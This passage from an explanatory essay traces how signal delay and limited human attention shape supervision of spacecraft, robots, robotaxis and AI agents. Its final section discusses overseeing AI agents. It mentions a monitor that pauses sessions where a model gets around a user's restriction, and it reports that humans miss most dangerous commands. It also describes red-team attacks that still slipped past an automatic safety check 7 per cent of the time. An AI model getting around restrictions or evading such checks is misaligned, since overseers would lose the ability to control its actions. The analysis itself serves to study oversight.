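| 3:15 pm | They pick up a signal from the backup computer |
| 4:00 pm | A review board meets |
| About 6:25 pm | A command sent at 1:54 pm could have arrived (calculated) |
| 5–6 July | Engineers work on recovery, and science stops |
| 7 July, 12:24 pm | The flyby command sequence begins |
| 14 July | The probe passes Pluto |

The probe had been compressing old data while storing the flyby sequence in the main computer's permanent memory, and the two jobs together overloaded the processor. The onboard software switched to the backup computer, put the probe in safe mode and radioed Earth. NASA found no fault in the hardware or software and blamed a timing flaw in the commands, a human planning error that fault protection had contained.

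Controllers knew the backup computer would take about an hour to start transmitting, and they found its signal when they expected it. They worked out the cause, then reloaded the flyby sequence onto the main computer and checked that it had arrived intact. They also cleared space on the data recorder and finished the compression.

They had about 70 hours between losing the signal and the start of the sequence, enough for fewer than eight consecutive round trips. The mission's leaders gave up all observations during that time to concentrate on the recovery. Lakdawalla reports that the mission lost 30 of the 496 observations planned from 4 July to the end of the close approach, and that none of the 30 was essential to the main goals.

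The same response during the flyby could have ruined the mission, because the probe would have been far past Pluto by the time a command arrived. Engineers had therefore given it an "encounter mode", in which a failed computer would restart and rejoin the sequence in about 7 minutes. They also scheduled the most important observations twice, far enough apart that one restart could spoil only one of them.

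### When stopping is not an option

To enter orbit, a spacecraft has to fire its engine at the right time and long enough for the planet's gravity to capture it. If it stops the burn halfway to wait for instructions from Earth, it flies past. The Soviet probe Mars 3 nearly flew past Mars in 1971, according to The Space Review's *Planetary orbit insertion failures (part 2)*. Inadequately tested software apparently miscalculated the change in speed and stopped a three-minute engine burn 26 seconds early. The probe ended up in an orbit that took almost 13 days instead of 25 hours. If the engine had stopped another 7 seconds earlier, the probe would not have entered orbit.

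JPL therefore reversed its usual priorities during such events. Fault protection had to ensure that the spacecraft finished the manoeuvre, even at some risk to the hardware. Engineers could also disable particular monitors or responses beforehand so that a false alarm would not interrupt the manoeuvre.

A lander falling towards the ground has no safe state to enter. It has to keep acting on its best estimate of its height and speed, even if that estimate is wrong.

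### Schiaparelli and the negative altitude

Schiaparelli, a European test lander, crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) traces the loss second by second. The capsule entered the atmosphere just after 14:42 UTC and opened its parachute at 14:45:23. The parachute made the capsule swing so violently that its rotation sensor reached the top of its range. The sensor worked properly and flagged that it had reached its limit.

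While the flag was set, the guidance software calculated as if the capsule were turning at the maximum rate in one direction, although it was really swinging back and forth. Engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured it, and it lasted much longer. At a maximum rate of 165 degrees a second, for example, 15 milliseconds would add an error of 2.5 degrees and a full second would add 165. The actual error was about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the capsule was almost upside down.

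The radar came on at 14:46:19 and correctly measured the distance to the ground. The software then converted this distance to a height using the capsule's calculated angle from the vertical:

height = distance × cos(angle)

With a distance of 4 kilometres and an angle of 165 degrees, the result is −3.9 kilometres, far below the surface of Mars.

The software detected that the radar and its own estimate disagreed. But the designers had considered only radar faults as a possible cause, and the capsule could not land without the radar, so they had programmed the software to use the radar after 5 seconds of disagreement. It did so without checking the angle. It released the parachute at 14:46:49 and fired the thrusters two seconds later. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the thrusters ran for 3 seconds instead of 30. The software turned them off because the negative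 height met its condition for having landed. The capsule fell about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 540 kilometres an hour.

Tolker-Nielsen recommends simple checks. A height cannot be negative, and it cannot drop from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second. A capsule receiving radar echoes from the ground cannot be facing the sky. After detecting the error, the software would also have needed another way to land the capsule. The inquiry board thought that the software could have used the radar to work out the capsule's angle, and that a soft landing might then have been possible.

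Simulations before the flight did not reveal the danger because their parachute model left out some of the forces that caused the swinging. Running such a simulation thousands of times does not correct a wrong assumption that every run shares, so the board wanted engineers to test deliberately chosen worst cases as well.

### Hakuto-R and the crater rim

Schiaparelli's software combined a correct radar reading with a wrong angle. The Japanese company ispace's first Hakuto-R lander crashed on the Moon in April 2023 after its software rejected a correct height reading.

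ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) explains that the lander crossed the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres. The measured height rose just as sharply. The software contained a filter to protect the lander from a broken altimeter, which rejected any measurement too far from the software's own estimate. The filter treated the jump as a sensor fault and blocked the altimeter's readings from then on.

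The lander slowed to less than 1 metre a second, as planned, but it was still about 5 kilometres above the surface when its estimated height reached zero. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell.

ispace had changed the landing site after completing a major design review in February 2021. The company ran many landing simulations, but they did not adequately represent the ground along the new route. A map of the crater could have told the software to expect a jump of 3 kilometres.

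Always trusting the altimeter would probably have saved Hakuto-R but not Schiaparelli, even though Schiaparelli's radar distance was correct. When two sources disagree, the software needs further evidence, such as a terrain map or the time since the descent began, to tell which one is wrong. Tolker-Nielsen recommends comparing a lander's readings with the timeline engineers prepared before the flight.

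### Two faulty commands from Earth

People on Earth can also disable a healthy spacecraft. On 29 August 1988, controllers sent new software to the Soviet probe Phobos 1, which was on its way to Mars. One wrong character produced a command that turned off the system controlling the probe's orientation. According to The Space Review, that command was meant only for tests on the ground, but the onboard software had no safeguard against using it in flight. The solar panels turned away from the Sun and the batteries ran down. Controllers discovered the error only when the probe failed to answer at its next scheduled contact, on 2 September.

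Viking Lander 1 had worked on Mars for a little over five years when its batteries began to fail. On 19 November 1982, controllers sent the lander a new charging routine (Mudgway, 1983, *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*). The new instructions overwrote the data it used to point its main antenna at Earth. One of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other worked only through that antenna, so the mistake interrupted communication in both directions.

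Engineers had added a timer to the lander in January 1982 in case its remaining receiver failed. After eight missed contacts, or 56 to 64 days, the lander would start transmitting without a command. But the timer did not restore the antenna's aim, so the backup still depended on the data that the faulty command had overwritten.

Engineers first suspected that low battery voltage had tripped a switch. They soon found the memory error and calculated where the antenna was probably pointing, then sent powerful signals, hoping some would get through. They stopped in March 1983, but JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) shows that they still planned to listen for an automatic transmission on 5 May. The lander never replied, so nobody could confirm that the antenna was its only problem.

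### A weaker link to Perseverance

Perseverance's radio fault in late 2026 reduced contact without ending it, because the rover still had its slow direct link to Earth. Jspace News reports that engineers found the backup radio's weakness only after bringing the rover out of safe mode. They then stopped using both radios and first looked for a way to restore the backup.

Mars Odyssey, one of the orbiters that relay data from the surface, had an unrelated fault at the same time. One of the spinning wheels that control its orientation stopped, leaving it with two when it needs three. Using its thrusters instead would use up its fuel in one or two months.

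On 20 November, *Trouble at Mars* (Wall, 2026) reported that Perseverance's team hoped to resume science by the end of the month. It called the fault an antenna problem, but Jspace News's more detailed account places it in the radios. On 1 December, *Pannes en série sur Mars* (Adrien, 2026) still described the rover as having communication problems.

### Would a faster link have helped?

The table separates what went wrong on each spacecraft from the time people needed to respond. For Mars, it gives the planet's range of delays, not the exact values on the day.

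| Spacecraft | Sensors | Onboard software | Commands from Earth | Delay or gap in contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Horizons | No fault found | Entered safe mode as designed | Overloaded the computer | 9-hour round trip |
| Schiaparelli | Rotation sensor reached its limit | Calculated a false angle and height | Played no part | Round trip of 6 to 45 minutes |
| Hakuto-R | Altimeter was correct | Rejected the correct height | Played no part | Round trip of about 2.6 seconds |
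| Phobos 1 | No known fault | Accepted a command meant for ground tests | Contained one wrong character | 4 days until the next contact |
| Viking Lander 1 | No known fault | Allowed new data to overwrite the antenna's aim | Used the wrong part of memory | 7 to 8 days between routine contacts |
| Perseverance | No known fault | Switched radios as designed | No known error | Slow direct link |

A shorter delay would have helped New Horizons most. Engineers could have checked each recovery step without waiting nine hours, and might have saved some of the lost observations, though the overload would still have happened.

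Schiaparelli's descent should have taken about 6 minutes, roughly the shortest possible time for a radio signal to travel to Mars and back. Even with no signal delay, controllers would have had only the 30 seconds between the radar coming on and the parachute's release to notice the negative height, trace it to the angle and send a correction. An onboard check could have caught the error in a fraction of a second.

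Hakuto-R already had a fast link, and ispace reports that the descent matched expectations until the scheduled landing time. Controllers needed a better measurement of the lander's height, which cutting 2.6 seconds from the round-trip delay would not have given them.

Earlier contact with Phobos 1 could have helped much more than a faster signal. If controllers had checked the probe soon after sending the new software, they might have found the mistake while the batteries still had power. Viking's controllers noticed the missing signal within a day, but the antenna was badly aimed, so a faster signal might still not have reached it.

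Viking's team would have benefited from a faster way to prepare commands. Operators entered them by hand, at 2 minutes each and no more than 24 at a time. The later recovery plan called for at least 30 commands every 20 minutes, which would have taken an hour to enter. New software solved this problem by February 1983, more than two months after the loss. Perseverance similarly needs a link that can carry more data, and a shorter signal delay would do little for its science.

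### Checking both the computer and the people

Onboard software and commands from Earth both need checks that work before contact returns. The software needs a test of whether its conclusions are physically possible, and a safe action to take if they are not. Commands need to be checked for dangerous effects before they are sent and again before the spacecraft carries them out.

Viking's controllers checked their commands by comparing the bits loaded at the ground station with the intended ones, which catches copying mistakes but not a sequence that was wrong from the start. After the loss, engineers used an old simulation program to work out where the faulty data had pointed the antenna. Running the new sequence through a suitable simulator before sending it might have revealed the problem in time.

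To keep the software simple, JPL's 1995 practice did not require onboard fault protection against operators' mistakes, though it allowed such protection and included some basic data checks. Simplicity is a reasonable aim, because a check can itself cause a failure, as Hakuto-R's altitude filter did. But Phobos 1 shows that a few commands that should never run in flight are worth blocking. A rule against turning off the pointing system would have been much simpler than software that evaluated every command.

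These cases cannot show how often either kind of failure happens, because they are a small selection of well-documented accidents and near misses that leaves out successful landings and bad commands caught in time. Two landers lost to software errors and two spacecraft lost after faulty commands do not show that the two risks are equal.

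## What supervision demands of people

Viking Lander 1 and Phobos 1 each had a team of controllers on Earth. When one person supervises several machines, a machine that needs help may have to wait while that person is busy with another, even if the link has no delay. The supervisor's attention then limits how much work the machines can do.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* offers a way to estimate how many machines one person can supervise. Neglect time is how long a machine can work without human attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with the machine before leaving it alone again. Their example is a simple robot that takes a compass direction from a person, drives until it meets an obstacle, and stops. Its neglect time is the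 time until it stops, so it needs attention more often where obstacles are closer together.

The number of machines one person can supervise is called the fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If a robot can work alone for 4 minutes (its neglect time) and then needs 1 minute of attention, one person can manage (4 + 1) / 1 = 5 robots, a number called the fan-out. The person spends a minute with each robot in turn and gets back to the first just as it needs help. When a person steers a robot continuously, the neglect time is close to zero and the fan-out is close to 1.

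Either raising the neglect time to 9 minutes or cutting the interaction time to 27 seconds would double the fan-out to 10. But a longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. A robot that drives at half the speed takes twice as long to reach the next obstacle but covers no more ground.

Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots. The person has to choose which robot to help, find out what has happened to it, plan what it should do, and turn the plan into commands. Olsen and Goodrich think finding out what has happened probably limits fan-out the most. A person who switches to a new robot sees what its camera shows, but has to search again for whatever is beside or behind it.

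People also step in early when they see a robot heading for a dead end or don't trust it, so a robot's neglect time in use can be shorter than its abilities would allow. Interaction time is hard to measure because much of it is spent thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured how long robots stayed active and how many a person could run, then used the equation to calculate interaction time. The equation is only a rough guide, and in *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) propose a model that they found more accurate than earlier ones.

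### What a delay does to the formula

The formula assumes that a robot gets help as soon as it needs it. If each robot in the example instead has to wait 5 minutes for help after it stops, it alternates between 5 minutes of work, including the minute of interaction as the formula does, and 5 minutes of standing idle. The table shows what happens if the person helps other robots during the delay and if the person stays with the same robot, as in move-and-wait.

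| Arrangement | Robots one person can handle | Robots working at any moment, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 5 | 5 |
| 5-minute delay, person helps other robots | 10 | 5 |
| 5-minute delay, person stays with the robot | 1.7 | 0.8 |

In the second row, the person still has only enough attention to keep five robots working. The delay appears to double the fan-out only because half the robots counted are idle at any time. A robot that could request help 5 minutes before needing it would avoid the wait, but one that gets stuck unexpectedly can't do that. A robot that carries on badly instead of stopping may do damage before help arrives.

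Olsen and Goodrich call communication delay "analogous to attentional neglect". A robot that receives no instructions for 5 minutes needs the same abilities whether the signal is still travelling or the person is busy elsewhere. They point out that methods engineers developed for long delays, such as driving between waypoints, also suit robots that people have to neglect.

The formula also assumes that requests arrive one at a time. If all five robots stop at once, the last one waits 4 minutes for the person, even with no signal delay.

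### The hardest cases and the least practice

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gives reasons to doubt the assumption behind fan-out that every minute of a person's attention is equally good. She wrote about industrial plants, where computers had taken over much of the routine control and operators remained responsible for abnormal conditions. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator. The remaining tasks are often the hardest, and the operator no longer gets practice from doing the easy ones.

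Bainbridge's argument applies to physical skill as well as to judgement. A practised operator knows how far to adjust a control and when, but someone who has spent months watching a computer do it may have lost that skill and may make the process oscillate when they take over. The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing, and someone who takes over when an alarm sounds has no time to find out. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

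Constant monitoring doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cites attention research in which even motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. If the computer decides faster than a person can, or uses more data, the person can't check each decision and can judge only whether the overall result seems acceptable.

Better automation can leave operators with less practice at taking over. Suppose an operator has to take over from a system once every 1,000 hours. An operator who works 1,600 hours a year gets one or two chances a year to practise. If engineers make the system ten times as reliable, the operator gets one chance about every six years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

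Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in an experiment published in 1995. People made navigation decisions with the help of a computer program, at several levels of automation. When the program failed, they had to decide alone. Slower decisions after the failure were associated with a poorer understanding of the situation, and people kept a better understanding when the automation had left them more control. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the poorer understanding was that people had been passively following the program instead of working through the problem. The experiment was too short to measure how skills fade over years, but it suggests that people can have trouble taking over even before they lose any skill.

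Both works also suggest remedies. Designers can leave people some of the decisions, so that they keep following the task. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise in a simulator if that was impossible. She also suggested designing displays that help them understand an unusual state quickly. These remedies can reduce the loss of skill and awareness, but most of them take up attention. If staying involved takes an extra minute with each robot in the earlier example, the fan-out falls from 5 to 3.

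### Robots on Earth, astronauts in orbit

Supervisory control can be useful even without a delay. With no delay, Hill's nut-removing program still saved time, and Brooks and Sheridan's system still reduced errors.

Saving attention is another benefit. Olsen and Goodrich describe an experiment in which people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot. They did many more sums and drove slightly better when the robot drove more autonomously, though very few people took part. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, consider how people can use the time this frees to manage more robots.

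Analog-1 showed that an astronaut on the International Space Station could steer a rover on Earth by hand. In the later Surface Avatar experiments, DLR and the European Space Agency (ESA) gave astronauts on the station several robots on Earth to control, and let them choose between steering a robot directly and giving it a task. Thomas Krueger, who leads ESA's robot interaction laboratory, says in the agency's *Orbiting astronaut oversees robot team on Earth* that the team wanted to find out which kind of control astronauts would choose.

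In July 2023, Frank Rubio commanded three robots in an imitation Martian landscape near Munich. DLR (2023) reports that he finished every task in the two-hour test and could adjust how much each robot did by itself. He used a humanoid robot, Rollin' Justin, to unload a lander and install a seismic sensor, and a rover to survey the terrain.

In July 2025, Jonny Kim had a larger team, with the humanoid Justin, a rover and two four-legged robots, one of them named Spot. According to ESA's *Training robots from space* (2025), Spot found its own way to fetch scattered sample containers. Kim then guided Justin to move them to a lander, partly by direct control and partly with preset commands. In another task, the rover carried the other four-legged robot to the entrance of a cave. ESA notes that robots such as the rover had needed full direct control in earlier sessions. DLR (2025) reports that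 Kim could turn to the next tasks while robots collected samples by themselves.

Kim could take direct control despite the delay, but he could steer only one robot at a time, and delegating let the others work too. This is limited evidence of what people would choose in general, because it comes from a few astronauts working through prepared tasks. The designers had also decided in advance what each robot could do alone, and Kim still used some direct control to move the containers.

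### Who helps a robotaxi?

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, provide a much larger test. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the remote staff who help their self-driving vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only offer information and advice. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should still be able to do something safe, such as pull off the freeway.

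Waymo's reply to the senator describes a similar system for its robotaxis. A car in an ambiguous situation sends a question to an available trained agent, who may have to check whether the car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car's software stays in control and can reject the answer. Agents don't watch the cars between requests, and the cars resolve most of their questions before anyone replies.

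The table combines the companies' replies with figures from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). It lists one-way signal delays, which leave out the time a person takes to respond.

| Company | One-way signal delay | What remote staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Give information and advice |
| May Mobility | Usually 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | Suggest or approve driving choices |
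| Tesla | Not disclosed | Change the path, or drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
| Waymo | Median of 150 ms in the US and 250 ms from abroad | Answer questions and suggest paths |
| Zoox | At worst 333 ms | Assess the scene and suggest paths |

A typical round trip for Waymo's signals takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, but the company says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", so most of that time must be spent finding an agent and waiting for the agent to look at the scene and reply. A car travelling at 35 miles an hour covers about 5 metres in 0.3 seconds and 78 metres in 5 seconds, so it has to avoid collisions by itself.

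Signal delay still affects the design. Waymo states that it has never used remote driving, because remote driving is much more sensitive to delay than giving advice. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla's exception is consistent with this reasoning, because a car at 10 miles an hour moves only 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Waymo also has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but by February 2026 it had used this only in training.

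Staffing would favour supervision over remote driving even if the delay were zero. Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and more than 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Remote driving would need a person for every moving car, which would mean 1,000 drivers if a third of the fleet were on the road. Either delay or staffing would be reason enough for Waymo's choice, so the choice isn't evidence of which mattered more.

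Nobody outside the companies can calculate how busy the agents are, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. With 43 active vehicles per agent, the agents would be busy all the time if, for example, each vehicle sent a request every 21.5 minutes and each request took 30 seconds to handle. Waymo argues that the number of requests reveals little about its cars because the cars resolve most questions themselves. That is a fair objection to using the number to measure driving ability, but outsiders would still need to know how many requests reach a person to judge whether there are enough staff.

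### A blackout and a school bus

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for a response.

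A calculation shows how such a backlog can form. If 500 cars request help at the same moment and 70 agents spend 30 seconds on each request, the last car waits 4 minutes for its answer. Eliminating the communication delay would shorten that wait by less than a second. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives a similar figure, more than 1,500, but describes it as the number of cars. Wang's count of stoppages is more likely to be right, because Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's San Francisco fleet at about 1,000 cars.

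Waymo's phone line for emergency services was overloaded too, and KQED reports that one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. From July 2026, a state law required companies to connect such callers to a person within 30 seconds. According to the city's transport authority, SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and the stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires.

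Some robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a university centre that studies technology law, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. The fan-out formula does not account for such jams, because it assumes that one machine's trouble does not stop the others.

After the blackout, Waymo changed its staffing and emergency procedures and gave its cars more autonomy. Its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told the city's supervisors that the company could now alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, so the cars would not need to send a query about each dark traffic light. A person can send that alert once instead of answering hundreds of separate queries.

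In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, a remote agent made a mistake that more staff or faster answers would not have prevented. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, describes how an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out, though there was no crash.

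Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the agent an outdated picture. That seems unlikely, because the bus was already showing its signals when the car stopped and still had its arms out when the car left. The agent may have misread the picture or had a poor view, but the investigators have not yet given a cause. The car's software correctly stopped, then accepted the agent's wrong answer, even though Waymo designed it to reject unsafe suggestions. A person who joins a scene for a few seconds has little time to build the understanding that Bainbridge's operators came in early to get.

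The opposite problem arises when a car doesn't detect that it needs help, because remote staff who wait for requests can't help a car that doesn't send one. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after three of them drove into a construction closure. Similar incidents in May had already led to a recall of 3,871 vehicles. Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones before the ban is lifted.

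### Scarce attention and narrow links

Scarce attention can therefore shift decisions to a machine, much as a long signal delay can. So can limited bandwidth. If one usable video stream took 0.5 megabits a second, a 1.5-megabit-a-second link like that of ETS-7 would let people watch three robots. If each robot instead sent a 1,000-byte report every ten seconds, the same link could serve nearly 1,900. But each robot would then have to interpret its own pictures and decide what to report, so the machine would take over part of the monitoring as well as the movement.

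A link can also fail completely. Axios reports that the San Francisco blackout knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights. A car that loses its connection has to find a safe place to stop without help, no matter how short the delay had been or how many agents are free.

The right remedy depends on the cause. More agents would have shortened the queue in San Francisco, but extra controllers could not get an answer to Mars faster than light can carry it. Compressing video lets more pictures through a narrow link, but people still have to look at them.

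## How far human oversight lags behind AI agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. When an agent works on a computer, the signal delay between it and its overseer (the person or team responsible for checking and correcting it) is usually a fraction of a second. But an overseer who is asleep or busy with other work may take minutes or hours to respond, while the agent can take its next action within seconds.

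### Four lags

Suppose a company tells an agent to remove duplicate records from its customer database, and the agent starts deleting the records of different people who share a name. The overseer first has to notice that something is wrong, then read the agent's log to understand what it has been doing and find the faulty rule. Next they have to decide whether to stop the agent, change its instructions, or let it finish and repair the damage. Finally, the correction has to take effect. The agent may stop at once, but a deletion job it started on another computer will keep running until someone stops that too.

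The table gives each lag an illustrative length and assumes that the agent acts once every five seconds. The overseer checks on it every half hour, so noticing a problem takes 15 minutes on average.

| Lag | Time | Actions in that time | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 15 min | 180 | Automatic alerts |
| Understanding | 6 min | 72 | Clear logs and summaries |
| Deciding | 3 min | 36 | Rules agreed in advance |
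| Taking effect | 1 min | 12 | A tested way to stop everything the agent has started |
| Total | 25 min | 300 | |

The overseer could have prevented most of the last 120 actions by pausing the agent before reading anything. Spacecraft likewise enter safe mode before people on Earth diagnose the problem.

Software can also pause an agent. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes a monitor that reviews the whole course of a long session for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. When this works, detection takes very little time and the agent does nothing while the user decides. The user still has to find any problem the monitor misses.

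### Counting the actions between reviews

An agent that acts every five seconds and is reviewed every half hour takes 360 actions between reviews. If the first one is a mistake, the agent may build on it 359 times before anyone looks.

Reading the full log would be impractical, because at ten seconds per action, 360 actions take an hour to read, and the agent takes 720 more in that hour. An overseer with six minutes could read a random tenth of the log, or 36 actions. That gives a 10 per cent chance of seeing a mistake that happened once, but almost a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one instance of a mistake that happened 20 times. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find repeated mistakes, but it is likely to miss a single disastrous command.

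The number of actions also matters less than how many of them are permanent. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models, and estimated that 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, about 3 of the 360 actions would be irreversible, and an overseer who approved only those would have one to review about every ten minutes. But the rate varies between agents, and one that answers customers' emails all day would take irreversible actions constantly. Any agent also needs a reliable way to recognise such actions before taking them.

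### How long agents run

The best public measurements come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can edit files and run commands. Anthropic measured the length of each turn, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, enough for nine actions at the rate in the example. The longest 0.1 per cent of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in early October 2025 and more than 45 minutes, enough for 540 actions, in early January 2026. The 45-minute threshold then fell slightly, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned to more tightly defined work after the holidays.

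Turn length is only a rough measure of unattended work. A user may watch a 45-minute turn from start to finish, or start a 45-second one and leave the room. A faster model also shortens turns without giving the user any more control. The figures cover interactive sessions, so they are weak evidence about jobs that people set up to run overnight. They are also almost a year old.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure adds up the running time of all agents, including those started by other agents, and divides it into eight-hour days. It comes to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday. This total doesn't show how much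 of the work is unattended. Three agents running beside each researcher during office hours would produce about that total, and a person could be present the whole time. One agent running day and night would produce about the same total but be left alone for 16 hours a day.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

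### From approving to interrupting

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions.

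Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with newcomers checking each step beforehand and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That fits the data, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction however closely they watched. The number of interruptions also doesn't show how many mistakes people missed. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have stepped in less because they had less to correct.

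Approvals proved a weak check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. To test how well people check requests, Anthropic had a research firm pay 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command.

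Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. People stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. If each action takes five seconds and each approval ten, an overseer reaches the 50th request in twelve and a half minutes. That is well short of Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching, although the two tasks differ.

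Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a separate program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The program blocked 937 of the commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed. Adding a human reviewer who performed like these testers would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

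Anthropic sells this product. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and the gap is very large. The evidence is strong that people who must approve a long series of routine actions miss most of the dangerous ones, but it is weaker on how the automatic check performs in ordinary use. In a separate test, the research organisation Apollo Research built attacks to get past the check, which still missed 7 per cent of them after Anthropic's improvements.

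On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. If the program blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

### Task difficulty is not running time

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the time horizon, a widely cited measure published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to show how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50 per cent.

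The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

A 27-hour task is one that would take a person 27 hours. METR notes that agents are typically several times as fast as people on the tasks they complete. At five times human speed, an agent would work for 5.4 hours and take nearly 3,900 actions at one every five seconds. An agent can also run all night on an easy task because it is stuck or waiting for a slow test.

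Confusing the two measures can make people seem more cautious than they are. Anthropic compares METR's horizon of nearly five hours for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, with the roughly 42 minutes that only the longest 0.1 per cent of turns exceeded. It warns that the two are not directly comparable, but still takes them as a sign that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. An agent seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 43 minutes, so these two figures alone only weakly support that conclusion.

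The exact horizon is also less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The type of work matters even more. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen than for software tasks.

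A longer horizon mainly increases the time an overseer needs to understand the work. Someone who would need 27 hours to do a job can't retrace all of it in a half-hour review, and the agent fails at about half of the jobs that long. METR can score its tasks automatically, and an overseer with a good automatic test can do the same, but judging whether a legal argument or a research plan is right may take hours.

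### What waits and what can be undone

Companies use five main arrangements for overseeing agents, often in combination.

| Arrangement | What waits | What proceeds | What the overseer can prevent or undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Every action | Nothing without an answer | Any action they refuse |
| Approval of a plan | The whole job, once | Every step after approval | A bad plan, before work starts |
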